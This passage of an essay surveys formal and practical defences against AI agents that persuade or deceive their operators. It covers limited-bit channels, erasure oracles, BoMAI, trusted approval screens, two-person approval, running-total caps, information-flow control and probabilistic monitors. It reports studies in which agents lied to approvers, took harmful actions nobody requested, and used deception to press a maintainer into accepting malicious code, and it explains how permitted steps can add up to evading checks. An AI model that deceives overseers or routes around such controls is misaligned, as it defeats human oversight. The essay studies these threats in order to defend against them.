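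But Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time, which gave participants plenty of reason to doubt it. An operator gets no such warning from an agent that reports accurately on 500 invoices and then misleads them about the next one, and may have stopped checking by then. The operator also depends on the agent for many of the facts needed to detect the deception, because the company bought the agent so that nobody would have to read every invoice.

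Higher stakes don't guarantee that people will be careful either. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of those where users approved actions by hand, the agent took a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Deleting records from a live database counted as seriously harmful. The people who approved these actions were doing real work and had something to lose. The figure for flagged sessions with the automatic check was 2.4%, but users could choose between the two modes, so the difference may partly reflect who chose which.

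None of these experiments tested people trained to resist an AI system's arguments. Such training might help a good deal, but an agent needs only one success, and over many attempts it is likely to get one even if the operator rarely makes mistakes. The agent can also concentrate on requests that the operator is already inclined to approve. The threshold that protects a sceptical operator offers little protection against such requests, and the petition experiments suggest that persuasion most often leads to action when people are already inclined to agree.

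An agent also has to be willing to persuade people. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models almost always refused to argue for extreme causes such as radicalisation, while Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost any request. Such refusals are unlikely to protect the finance office, because a message recommending a cleaning firm looks ordinary. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in its tests had, without authorisation, used deception to press the maintainer of a software project to approve malicious code (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*).

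## Can the channel to people be made safe?

A company that can't count on its operators to resist persuasion can still change what reaches them, what the agent gains by persuading them, or what their approval triggers. Researchers have developed designs of each kind and proved theorems about some of them. The theorems differ most in what they assume about the agent. A cap on the number of possible messages limits any agent, like the sandbox proof, but a design that removes the motive to persuade works only if the agent pursues what its designers reward.

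### Fewer possible messages

Suppose the agent can communicate with the operator only by picking one message from a fixed list of 2ᵇ messages. Its choice carries *b* bits, so one bit allows two messages and ten bits allow 1,024. Suppose also that, for each message, the probability that the operator would do something harmful after reading it is at most ε.

An agent that chose blindly would cause harm with probability at most ε. But the agent may know that the operator is tired today, or trusts a particular supplier, and may pick the one message that would work. Harm is then possible whenever at least one message on the list would work. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, so

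probability of harm ≤ 2ᵇ × ε.

Nothing in this argument depends on the agent's skill or intentions. If ε is one in a million, the bound grows as follows:

| Bits | Possible messages | Probability of harm is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 in a million |
| 10 | 1,024 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 15 | 32,768 | About 1 in 30 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | No guarantee, because the bound exceeds 1 |

The finance agent's 200-word messages, at about 2,000 bits each, are far off the bottom of this table.

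Anything the operator can observe counts as a message, including silence and timing. An agent that can answer yes, answer no or stay silent has three possible messages. If it can also choose which second of a given minute to answer in, it has 121, or nearly seven bits. The sandbox can remove the options of timing and silence by releasing every answer at a fixed time and replacing silence with a default answer. Engineers could prove that it does both, provided their model of the sandbox includes the clock.

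Repeated questions use up the allowance quickly. Ten yes-or-no answers form one of 1,024 sequences, and ε then has to hold for each whole sequence. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives an example in which the designers trust any message of up to five bits but need an answer with 1,024 possible values, so they ask two AIs for five bits each. This is fine if the designers can verify one half before they ask for the other. If they can verify only the complete answer, two individually harmless halves may combine into a harmful message. The paper also requires that the AI's reward depend on one answer at a time, so that it has no reason to spread a plan over several.

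The hard part is justifying ε, which is a claim about people, but a short list makes that claim easier to examine. With a list of eight messages, the company can read every one and decide in advance what the operator will do after each, which nobody can do for every possible 200-word message.

But ε has to include the harm done by wrong answers as well as by manipulation. If one new payee in a hundred is a swindler, and the operator adds every payee the agent vouches for, then ε for the message "yes" is about one in a hundred, and the bound for even a one-bit channel is 2%. Limiting the channel to a few bits therefore gives good protection only where a wrong answer does little damage.

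A prediction can also come true because people believe it. If an AI predicts that a share will rise, investors who believe it may push the price up. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it. They also suggest a way to ask for advice whose quality is hard to measure. A funder could back both the research project the AI picks and another chosen at random, then reward the AI according to how much better its choice turned out.

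If the finance agent could send only messages from a fixed list, it could report "over the limit", "payee not on the list" or "possible duplicate", but it couldn't explain why an unusual invoice is probably fine. The operator would have to open the invoice and check whether it was.

### Answers that a program can check

The length of the agent's answer matters less if a program checks the answer before any person sees it and passes on only what it can verify. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an agent that interacts only with a theorem prover and may only add to a library of formal facts. Its training would cover only mathematics and computer science, so it would know little about the rest of the world and would never learn to talk to people about anything else. They propose using such agents to automate the expert labour that verification needs.

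A company could submit the statement that its sandbox satisfies its policy and learn only whether the library now contains a proof. A false statement can't enter the library unless the proof checker is faulty. The reply carries one bit, as long as it arrives at a fixed time. People shouldn't read the proof, because its names and comments can contain ordinary prose that might persuade them.

When a question has many valid answers, the agent can still communicate by choosing among them. Suppose the finance office wants a schedule for paying 20 invoices over the next five working days, and each invoice can be paid on any of those days. There are 5²⁰ valid schedules, about 95 trillion, so the agent's choice can carry about 46 bits. If the office instead asks for the cheapest schedule, with a fixed rule for breaking ties, only one answer is valid. Nora Ammann had this kind of provably unique answer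 in mind, though proving that no cheaper schedule exists is harder.

*Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, a blog post by Christiano (2010), applies the same idea with much stronger isolation. It relies on homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer run a program while the program, its data and its results all stay encrypted. The owner runs the AI this way and receives an encrypted answer, which a checking program tests without decrypting it. The owner then decrypts a single bit that shows whether the answer passed, and decrypts the answer only if it did.

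The argument for isolation is a proof by contradiction. If the encrypted AI affected the outside world in a way an observer could detect with feasible computing, the observer could distinguish it from an encrypted harmless program, which would break the encryption. The guarantee is therefore as good as the encryption, which in 2010 rested on the assumption that a certain lattice problem is too hard to solve. The guarantee also requires the owner to keep the secret key away from the AI. Christiano warns that equipment handling the key might leak it physically, and describes the known encryption methods as very inefficient.

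Christiano wanted to ask the boxed AI to design another AI and prove that the new one was safe. In the comments, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, thought it very unlikely that people would learn to verify a mind built by a hostile superintelligence before they could build a safe one themselves. Christiano replied that checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so people would mainly need a formal language for stating what "safe" means. The difficult part is then writing that specification.

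Another commenter suggested asking for a textbook on how to build a safe AI, which people could study until they understood every step. Christiano rejected this as too powerful a channel. I think he was right, because a textbook works by changing its readers' minds, and no program can check that it does so without deceiving them.

Few office questions have answers that a program can check. If the agent found which unpaid invoices add up to a transfer of 7,312, a program could confirm the answer by adding them, but no program can check whether Hartwell has cleaned the office.

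### An AI rewarded only when nobody reads its answer

An AI that gains nothing from its readers has no reason to manipulate them. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a question-answering AI built on this principle. It predicts some quantity *F*, such as a company's profit, by giving an answer *o*. With some small probability, an "erasure" event *E* then occurs, and nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the true value of *F* and rewards the AI for accuracy. If no erasure occurs, the designers shut the AI down with a reward of zero, and only afterwards read the answer. The reward is

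*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *I* is 1 if *E* occurs and 0 otherwise, and *S* is a score such as −(*F* − *o*)², which is highest on average when *o* equals the expected value of *F*.

When it answers, the AI doesn't know whether an erasure will occur. Its expected reward is

P(*E*) × (expected score if nobody reads the answer) + (1 − P(*E*)) × 0.

The part of the reward that involves readers is zero whatever the AI writes. The reward depends only on the case where nobody reads the answer, so the best answer is an honest prediction of what *F* will be in that case. An answer that persuaded its readers would earn nothing, because the reward is already fixed by the time they see it.

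Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. For a company that would otherwise make 6, the trained network should predict 6. If people read this prediction, the company makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The network's error fell to zero when its predictions went unread, but not when people read them.

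An AI rewarded for accuracy after publication could do better by answering 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Its prediction would be perfect because it had caused the result. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) uses a causal diagram to explain the difference. In the unread-answer design, the reward doesn't depend on anything that happens in the actual world after people read the answer, so the AI has no incentive to make a self-fulfilling prophecy.

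These conclusions assume that the AI maximises exactly this reward, an assumption that a proof using havoc semantics doesn't need. If training gave the AI some other goal, or text planted by a swindler diverted it, the zero reward wouldn't stop it from writing a persuasive answer. The automatic scoring must also resist tampering. And after an erasure, nobody may put the same question to another AI whose answer people might read, because the original AI could anticipate this and predict a world that contains the other AI's answer.

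The design requires the company to sometimes manage without the answer and still find out the truth. If the finance office asks for the probability that an invoice is fraudulent, and erases one answer in a hundred, someone must thoroughly investigate the invoices whose answers were erased, without help from the agent. The answers people read are only as good as the scoring of the erased ones. The design therefore suits forecasts with a clear result, and can't help with questions that nobody ever settles.

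### An operator sealed in with the AI

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) let a person read everything the AI writes, but delay any effect on the outside until the AI can no longer benefit from it. Their AI, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with an operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. When the operator presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining rewards are zero.

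BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise reward in the current episode. It could persuade the operator to do something outside, but that episode's rewards would already be fixed by the time the operator acted.

But an AI acts on what it believes, and it might believe, for example, that its reward is whatever number the computer has stored, which someone could change after the operator leaves. Cohen and colleagues therefore prove a theorem about the world models that BoMAI comes to use. They call a model benign if, roughly, the rewards it predicts for an episode don't depend on outside events that the AI's actions in that episode cause.

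BoMAI starts with many possible models and gives each an initial weight proportional to βˡ. Here *l* is the amount of memory the model uses to predict events during an episode, and β is a number between 0 and 1. A small β penalises memory heavily: with β = 0.01, three extra memory cells reduce a model's weight a millionfold. In each episode, BoMAI plans with the model that is most probable given what it has seen. The theorem is that

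as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1.

The proof combines three statements:

- BoMAI's chosen model eventually predicts very accurately.
- If β is small enough, the chosen model probably also ends up using no more memory than a perfectly accurate model needs.
- Any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than that.

A model that satisfies the first two statements can't be one of those described in the third, so it must be benign.

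Cohen and colleagues assume the last statement instead of proving it. Their intuition is that a model needs extra memory to track the outside world as well as the room. As preliminary evidence, they cite game-playing programs, the better of which use more memory in larger environments. They also assume that nobody tampers with the computer, that the room really is sealed, and that a correct description of the world is among BoMAI's starting models. That last assumption makes the algorithm far too demanding to run. The theorem also sets no time limit on "eventually", so it gives no assurance about any particular early episode.

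Even then, the theorem concerns the AI's motives and not the quality of its answers. BoMAI earns its reward by convincing the operator, and it may do so with a false answer. Cohen and colleagues accept this because they don't regard deception in this setting as dangerous. If a solution turns out to be faulty, a better-informed team can go back in, hear a new proposal, and then ask for the best argument against it. This plan is reasonable where mistakes do little harm and come to light quickly, but it is less reassuring if the first wrong answer is the design of a drug or a power station.

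The sealed door also keeps the operator from checking anything outside, such as by phoning the office manager about Hartwell, without ending the episode. A finance office could use a weaker version, in which the operator's commands take effect only after a conversation with the agent ends. That would leave time for a phone call, but the theorem wouldn't apply, because an ordinary agent may care about what happens after the conversation.

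### Approval screens that the agent cannot write

A more practical remedy lets the agent talk but gives it no control over the screen where the operator approves an action. The Verifiable Action Card, described earlier, works this way.

Irshad and colleagues compared the card with an ordinary approval request, using 13 attacks and 11 legitimate tasks. Across the models, attacks succeeded 78% of the time with no approval step. An ordinary request, which the attacker could influence because its wording came from the web page, only lowered that to 72%. The card's perfect record depended partly on a simulated user who refused every action the card marked as high-risk.

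Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, have a machine-checked proof about a similar system. Its central result is that if the system carries out an action under some approval, the approver approved exactly that action beforehand. Another result is that each approval works at most once. The central result depends on three assumptions:

- The approver decides from the trusted part of the screen, not from the agent's explanation.
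- Only the holder of the approval device can register it.
- The software that displays the request shows the same action that it asks the device to sign.

When they dropped any one of these, the proof tool found a way for the guarantee to fail.

A persuasive agent threatens the assumption about what the approver reads. Kodathala and colleagues simulated approvers on a set of tasks in which the agent lied about its actions. When the approver compared the trusted screen with the task, 3% of attacks succeeded, compared with 54% when the agent wrote the description. When the approver believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible, 54% of attacks succeeded even with the trusted screen. Removing the explanation reduced this to 5%. A company should therefore probably keep the agent's words off the approval screen, although the operator may already have read them elsewhere.

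Fifteen current language models, tested as approvers, refused 30% of attacks when they saw only the agent's description and 98% when they saw the trusted screen. With the trusted screen, they also refused some requests unnecessarily, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. A simulated human approver gave in to repeated requests about half the time, even with limits on how often the agent could ask.

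*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 80 volunteers each used one of four approval screens to judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Many of the unsafe requests looked harmless unless the reviewer knew what the agent had done earlier.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
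|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Better information clearly helped. The gain from organising it around the consequence is less certain, because the study was small and the margin of error includes zero. With the best screen, people still approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, even though nobody was trying to persuade them.

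A trusted screen guarantees that the details of the action are shown correctly, but not that the payee is genuine. For a new payee, the finance office could add facts to the screen that the agent doesn't supply, such as whether a signed contract exists and when the firm was registered. An empty contract field next to Hartwell's name might prompt the phone call that exposes the fraud.

The study's figures also indicate that an operator with 50 requests a day would spend about 28 minutes on them instead of 14, and would turn down a few more legitimate requests.

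### Two approvers

Many companies already require two people to sign for large payments. A sandbox can enforce this rule, and engineers can prove that it never adds a payee unless two different operators have approved that exact payee.

Suppose each attempt to persuade an approver has a 5% chance of success, and the agent makes 20 independent attempts. With one approver, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If two approvers must both agree and they judge independently, the chance that an attempt persuades both is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, and the chance of at least one success in 20 falls to 1 − 0.9975²⁰, or about 5%.

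Dalrymple and colleagues use the same multiplication for redundant components in a machine, and state that the failures must be independent. Two people who read the same message from the same agent don't fail independently. Suppose one message in ten is convincing and fools each reader half the time, while the other nine fool nobody. Each approver is still fooled by 5% of messages. But a convincing message fools both approvers a quarter of the time, so both are fooled by 2.5% of all messages, ten times the 0.25% expected if their failures were independent.

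| Who approves | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance of at least one success in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 5% | 64% |
| Two people, independently | 0.25% | 5% |
| Two people who read the same messages, one in ten of them convincing | 2.5% | 40% |
| Two people who always react alike | 5% | 64% |

The third row applies to an agent that doesn't know which messages are convincing. If the agent does know and sends only those, each attempt has a 25% chance of fooling both approvers, and at least one of 20 attempts is almost certain to succeed.

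The company can make the two approvers' judgements more independent by sending the agent's messages to only one of them. The other sees the trusted screen and the company's records, and phones the office manager on a number from the staff directory. The sandbox can enforce this restriction, but it can't stop the first approver from repeating the agent's argument to the second. Two copies of the same AI model would be poor substitutes for two people, since a message that fools one copy is likely to fool the other.

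Requiring a second approver does not help against an agent that can persuade anyone, because the agent would persuade both approvers. The rule still protects against a single dishonest employee as well as it always has.

Requiring two independent approvals also blocks more legitimate requests. If two people using the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' study judged independently, both would approve about 6% of the unsafe requests, down from 24% with one approver, and about 74% of the legitimate ones, down from 86%. Each request would also take up two people's time.

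### A definition of manipulation

All these remedies avoid dealing with the content of the agent's messages. A sandbox could restrict that content directly if someone defined manipulation precisely enough for a verifier to check for it.

The most developed attempts concern deception. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) defines belief, intention and deception only in terms of how agents behave. Under these definitions, an agent deceives a target only if the target believes something false, the agent does not believe it, and the agent intends the decision that results. The paper's example is a war game in which a weak defender convinces an attacker that the defender is strong, so that the attacker stays away.

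Intention is the hardest of these to pin down. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) explains that, under the definition, an agent intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. The test is whether the other policy would serve the agent's goals just as well if the outcome were guaranteed. Suppose the finance agent sends a glowing report on Hartwell when it could have sent a plain one. If the plain report would have served its goals just as well with Hartwell's approval guaranteed, the agent wrote the glowing report in order to get Hartwell approved.

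This definition is clear, but to apply it a verifier would have to know what the agent prefers, what it believes, and how the operator would respond to each possible message. Havoc semantics deliberately assumes nothing about the agent's preferences or beliefs, and predicting the operator's responses still depends on the same unproved assumptions about psychology. Researchers can estimate some of this by running an agent under many altered conditions, but the results would be statistical and would apply only to the version tested.

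The definition also excludes accidents, such as an agent that believes the swindler's invoice and passes on its contents.

Manipulation is broader than deception, and its definition is less settled. For their experiments, Akbulut and colleagues define it as influencing people by deliberately circumventing or weakening their capacity to reason, with deception as a special case. That definition was enough to design a study, but a proof would also need a formal definition of circumventing someone's reasoning. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

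Reading an agent's message isn't enough to tell whether the agent is helping or exploiting someone, because the words can be the same in both cases. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a health agent that tells someone to stand up. The agent is helping if it does so because the person's vital signs suggest a risk, but it may be exploiting them if it does so mainly to meet an insurer's requirements.

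A company can settle for a cruder property that the sandbox can enforce. For example, the agent could fill in a form where the sandbox copies every figure from the company's records and always shows the same 20 facts about a payee. This guarantees that the form matches the records and that the agent hasn't left out an awkward fact. But the agent could no longer tell the operator which of the 20 facts matters today, and that is much of the reason for letting it write messages.

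## Can permitted actions add up to a forbidden result?

An agent can also cause losses without messaging the operator. Suppose the finance agent makes forty payments of 450 to an approved supplier whose goods never arrive. Each payment is within the limit of 500, but together they total 18,000. The proved property allows this because it limits each payment separately.

### Limits on a running total

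The company can add a cap on the total. Let T(*s*) be the amount already paid out in state *s*, and let the cap be 5,000. The sandbox makes a payment of *x* only if

T(*s*) + *x* ≤ 5,000,

and then adds *x* to the total. The total starts at zero, and no payment can take it past the cap, so by induction it never exceeds 5,000, however the agent divides or times its requests. Eleven payments of 450 bring the total to 4,950. A twelfth would make it 5,400, so the sandbox refuses.

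The containment theorem already covers such rules, because a policy can refer to the recorded state, which includes the total. The step limit that Moon and Varshney proved for PocketFlow works the same way.

If the total counted towards the cap resets each month, the agent can pay out 4,950 on 31 March and another 4,950 on 1 April. A cap on any 30 consecutive days prevents this, but the sandbox has to store the date of every recent payment. The sandbox must also check and update the total in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two requests for 450 could arrive together when the total is 4,500. Each would pass the check, because 4,950 is under the cap, and the total would end at 5,400. Moon and Varshney's formal description does not cover several processes running at once, so their proof would not rule out this mistake.

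A cap also blocks genuine payments in a busy month. If forty genuine invoices for 450 each came in, payments would stop at the eleventh, just as they would with fraudulent invoices, and the operator would have to decide whether to raise the cap.

### Two harmless answers that reveal a secret

Information is harder to add up than money. Suppose the agent may ask the payroll system for the total salary of any group of five or more people, but not for anyone's individual salary. It learns that ten people together earn 600,000, and that nine of them together earn 530,000. Both questions are permitted, but subtracting one answer from the other shows that the tenth person earns 70,000.

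The payroll system could refuse any question about a group that differs from an earlier group by one added or removed person. This isn't enough. Suppose, for simplicity, that it allows totals for pairs. Ann and Bo earn 130,000 together, Bo and Cy earn 120,000, and Ann and Cy earn 110,000. No pair is another pair with one person added or removed, but Ann's salary is

(130,000 + 110,000 − 120,000) ÷ 2 = 60,000.

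A better check treats every answer as an equation. Before answering a new question, the system uses routine algebra to work out whether all the equations together would determine any one salary. The check depends only on who is in each group, so a refusal reveals nothing about what they earn.

Even this check allows close estimates. If everyone in a group of ten earns at least 50,000 and the group's total is 505,000, nobody in it earns more than 55,000. The check also can't account for what the agent knows from other sources. If a job advertisement discloses one salary in a group, the agent may be able to calculate another from the remaining equations.

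*Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) introduced a guarantee, called differential privacy, that holds whatever the questioner already knows. The system adds random noise to each answer, so that changing one person's salary changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is a number the owner chooses. The guarantee weakens with each answer, and after *k* answers the factor is at most e^(*k*ε). With ε = 0.1, that limit is about 1.1 for one answer, 2.7 for ten and 22,000 for a hundred. The owner can therefore cap the sum of the ε values, much as the finance office caps its payments.

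But the noise must be large enough to hide any one person's contribution. If salaries run up to 100,000 and ε is 0.1, the standard method gives an average error of 1,000,000. That error would make the total for ten people useless, but it would be less than 0.2% of a 600 million total for 10,000 people.

### What a monitor can enforce

A history, or trace, is everything a system does in one run, in order. A check on single actions uses only the latest request, while a check on histories can also use what came before it. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) proves that a monitor that watches one run and stops it before a violation can enforce only safety properties. A rule is a safety property if every history that breaks it does so at a definite point, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation.

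The 5,000 cap on total payments is a safety property, because any payment that takes the total past 5,000 permanently violates it. A rule against sending any outside message after reading the payroll file is also a safety property. "Every genuine invoice is eventually paid" is not one, because an unpaid invoice might still be paid later, and a monitor that can only block actions can't make the agent pay it.

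In practice, a monitor can enforce only some safety properties. It must be able to detect the relevant events and stop them, and it must store enough of the history, which for the cap is a single number.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* describes a monitor with memory that suspends each requested action, calculates the state that would follow, and checks that state against the policy. If the new state is acceptable, the monitor saves it and lets the action proceed. Otherwise, the monitor discards the new state and returns the reason to the agent, so the agent can try something else. The finance office can build its cap this way. If it uses a policy language that evaluates each request on its own, such as Cedar, the surrounding software must track the total and supply it with every request.

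### Secrets are not properties of a single history

Some forms of secrecy fall outside Schneider's class. Suppose the payroll system sends the agent the same routine report at 9:00 if Dana's salary is 70,000 and at 9:05 if it is 80,000. Neither history looks wrong on its own, since reports may arrive at either time. Someone can detect the leak only by comparing the two histories and seeing that the time depends on the salary.

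*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2010) gives a general account of requirements like this. A system satisfies an ordinary property if each history it can produce is acceptable on its own, but whether it satisfies a hyperproperty depends on the whole set of those histories. Non-interference, the kind of secrecy that seL4's developers proved, is a hyperproperty because checking it requires comparing what an observer sees in different histories.

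A verifier can check many such requirements before the system runs. For example, it can compare two copies of the program that have different secrets and prove that their visible outputs always match. A monitor observes only the run that happens, so to protect the secret it has to enforce a stricter rule, such as withholding everything that might depend on Dana's salary.

Secrecy also complicates refinement, the method of proving that software does only what a simpler model can do. Suppose the model allows the report to arrive at 9:00 or 9:05 whatever Dana earns, so the arrival time doesn't reveal her salary. Now suppose the real software delivers it at 9:00 if she earns 70,000 and at 9:05 if she earns 80,000. The model allows both times, so the refinement proof succeeds, but the software leaks the salary.

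The containment theorem is sound for the policies it covers, which are conditions on individual steps. A company that also wants secrecy needs a separate proof. Refinement does not preserve every form of non-interference, a formal secrecy property, so seL4's developers used a form that it does preserve.

### Secure parts can make an insecure whole

Two programs can together reveal a secret that neither reveals alone. Suppose they share a random number between 0 and 999,999. One publishes the random number, 318,204. The other adds Dana's salary to it, keeps only the last six digits, and publishes 388,204. Each published number is equally likely to be any value in the range, so neither alone gives any information about the salary. But anyone who sees both can subtract the first from the second to get Dana's salary, 70,000.

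*A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets Closed Under Selective Interleaving Functions* (McLean, 1994) examines which ways of connecting systems preserve secrecy properties that depend on what an observer considers possible. These properties generally still hold when systems run side by side without interacting, or when one passes its output to the next in a chain. They generally don't hold under feedback, where each system's output becomes the other's input, or under refinement. Agents that answer one another's messages form a feedback loop, so proving secrecy for each of two agents separately may not prove it for the pair.

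Payment limits combine more simply, by addition. If two agents each have a proved cap of 5,000, together they can pay out at most 10,000. A company running 30 such agents could lose up to 150,000. If it meant 5,000 to be the most it could lose, it needs a single cap on their combined payments.

### Can a permission leak through permitted commands?

A sequence of permitted actions can also give the agent a new permission. Suppose the finance agent may update the staff directory. Later, the company lets anyone listed there as finance staff edit the list of approved payees. The agent can now create a helper program, list it as finance staff, and have it add a payee. Each rule is reasonable, but together they give the agent a power the company meant to reserve for the operator.

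Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied whether such leaks can be detected in advance. In their model, a table records which rights each user or program has over each file or other object. A command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or removes rights, or creates or destroys users and objects. They asked whether any sequence of commands can put a given right into a cell that didn't contain it.

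In "Protection in Operating Systems" (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no algorithm can decide, for every set of commands, whether those commands can leak a given access right. They constructed commands that simulate an arbitrary computer program, using one cell of the table of access rights for each cell of the program's memory. A final command grants the right only if the program stops. An algorithm that could detect leaks for every set of commands would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

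An algorithm can answer the question if the rules are simpler. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed that one exists when each command performs only one basic operation. One also exists when commands can't create new users or objects, because the table then has a fixed size and finitely many possible contents. Even a small table with ten users, ten objects and three kinds of right has 300 yes-or-no entries, which allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

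As with the earlier undecidability objection, the company can avoid the problem by choosing rules simple enough to verify. The helper in the staff directory shows why those rules should not let the agent create new parties and then edit the records that decide what those parties may do.

Zhou and colleagues avoid one source of leaks by having every sub-agent inherit the restrictions of the agent that created it. A parent can give a sub-agent fewer powers than its own, for example by letting it calculate but not read or write files. The type checker rejects any program that tries to give a sub-agent more. Folder access works similarly. To use a folder, a program must hold a special value that stands for it, and the program can narrow that value to a subfolder but can't make one for a folder outside it. A parent therefore gains no new permissions by splitting a task among sub-agents.

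### Tracking where data came from

A monitor that sees only requests may not detect that the text in an outgoing message came from a payroll file the agent read three steps earlier. Information-flow control addresses this by labeling each piece of data with its restrictions. When the agent combines two pieces, the result carries the restrictions of both, so merging a confidential file with a public one produces a confidential file.

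*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to agents that read untrusted text. Its system, CaMeL, uses two language models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other extracts facts from the untrusted text but can't call any tools. The software that runs the program records where each value came from and who may see it, and checks this record against a policy before every tool call.

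Suppose the operator asks the agent to send the cleaning contract to the office manager, and a swindler has hidden instructions in the contract. The instructions can't add a new step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never read the contract. They might still cause the model that reads the contract to return the wrong email address. But the address would carry a label showing that it came from an untrusted document, and the policy could block the message.

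On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. Many companies could reasonably accept that reduction in exchange for the guarantees.

Debenedetti and colleagues exclude attacks that change only what the agent tells the user. Planted text might make the agent summarize an email falsely, and CaMeL would not prevent this as long as no private data leaked and no tool call changed. The misleading recommendation of Hartwell Cleaning is one of these excluded attacks. The design also assumes that the model writing the program is trying to help. A dishonest model could write the swindler's address into the program itself, and a policy that trusts everything in the program would allow it.

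A company could also use labels to ensure that data from customer A never reaches customer B, even if the agent writes its own programs to process both customers' data. Zhou and colleagues built information-flow control into their system by reusing an existing Haskell library instead of writing new enforcement code for agents.

However, labels don't solve the salary problem. Every total depends on confidential salaries, so a strict system would label them all confidential and release none. If the company wants totals, it needs an exception that removes the label from them. The agent can then ask for the total for ten people and the total for nine of them, and subtract to find the tenth person's salary. The exception therefore needs its own check on the history of questions, such as the algebraic check described above.

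### Adding up uncertain risks

Labels may also depend on guesses. A company might use a language model to judge whether a document contains private data, and the model will sometimes be wrong. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* describes a monitor that combines the probabilities attached to such guesses over a whole sequence of actions.

In its example, an agent tries to send two messages to an outside service. A classifier estimates a 0.45 probability that the first mentions a confidential client and a 0.25 probability that the second does. A monitor that treats a message as sensitive only when that message's probability reaches 0.5 would pass both. But the probability that at least one mentions the client could be as high as 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70, and would still be 1 − 0.55 × 0.75, or about 0.59, if the two were independent.

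How the probabilities combine depends on whether the errors are related. Suppose an agent removes private data from file A, merges the result with file B, and sends the merged file to a supplier. File A has a 0.9 chance of containing private data, file B has a 0.2 chance, and the removal tool fails 10% of the time. The merged file contains private data if B does, or if A does and the tool fails.

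If all three events are independent, the chance of a leak is

0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272.

But the risks may not be independent. In the worst case, the tool fails only when A contains private data, and B is sensitive only when the cleaned version of A is not. The first condition raises the risk from A from 0.09 to 0.1, and the second means the risks don't overlap, so the total is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A company that blocks any action with a risk of 0.3 or more would block this one based on the worst case, but would allow it when assuming independence.

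Assuming that failures are independent leads to larger errors when an agent repeats the same precaution. If a tool misses a type of private data once, it will probably miss it again. Running it twice might seem to cut a 10% failure rate to 1%, but the rate could still be 10%.

Finding the exact worst case means considering every combination of facts, and each new fact doubles the number of combinations. The monitor therefore solves an easier problem that involves only single facts and pairs of facts. Its estimate of the worst case may be too high, but it is provably never too low.

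The researchers tested the monitor on sequences of computer commands from the Intercode benchmark, adding a final step that sent the result outside. Some sequences had a worst-case risk above the company's threshold, and the table shows what share of these each method blocked.

| Method | Threshold 20% | Threshold 50% | Threshold 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine the risks for the worst case | 100% | 100% | 100% |
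| Combine the risks as if independent | 60.0% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| Turn each probability into yes or no first | 71.6% | 70.2% | 93.9% |

The worst-case method blocked no sequence unnecessarily in these tests and took about 0.2 seconds on average. Assuming independence can also make a monitor too strict. In a variant where the sensitivities of all the input files were known to be positively correlated, a monitor that assumed independence blocked many sequences unnecessarily. At the 20% threshold, only 61% of the sequences it blocked should have been blocked, compared with 98% for the new method.

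These results show that the calculation works, but not that it would catch real leaks, because the researchers generated the classifiers' probabilities at random. They also left out the more complicated sequences, for which they couldn't calculate the exact answer.

Risk also accumulates over long tasks. If an agent merges 100 files and each has a 1% chance of containing private data, the worst-case risk that the merged file contains private data is 100%. The monitor then has to block the action or ask a person, and people become less attentive when they are asked often. The method also needs a rule for how each command passes private data along. This rule is easy to write for copying a file, but nobody can write one in advance for a program the agent hasn't invented yet.

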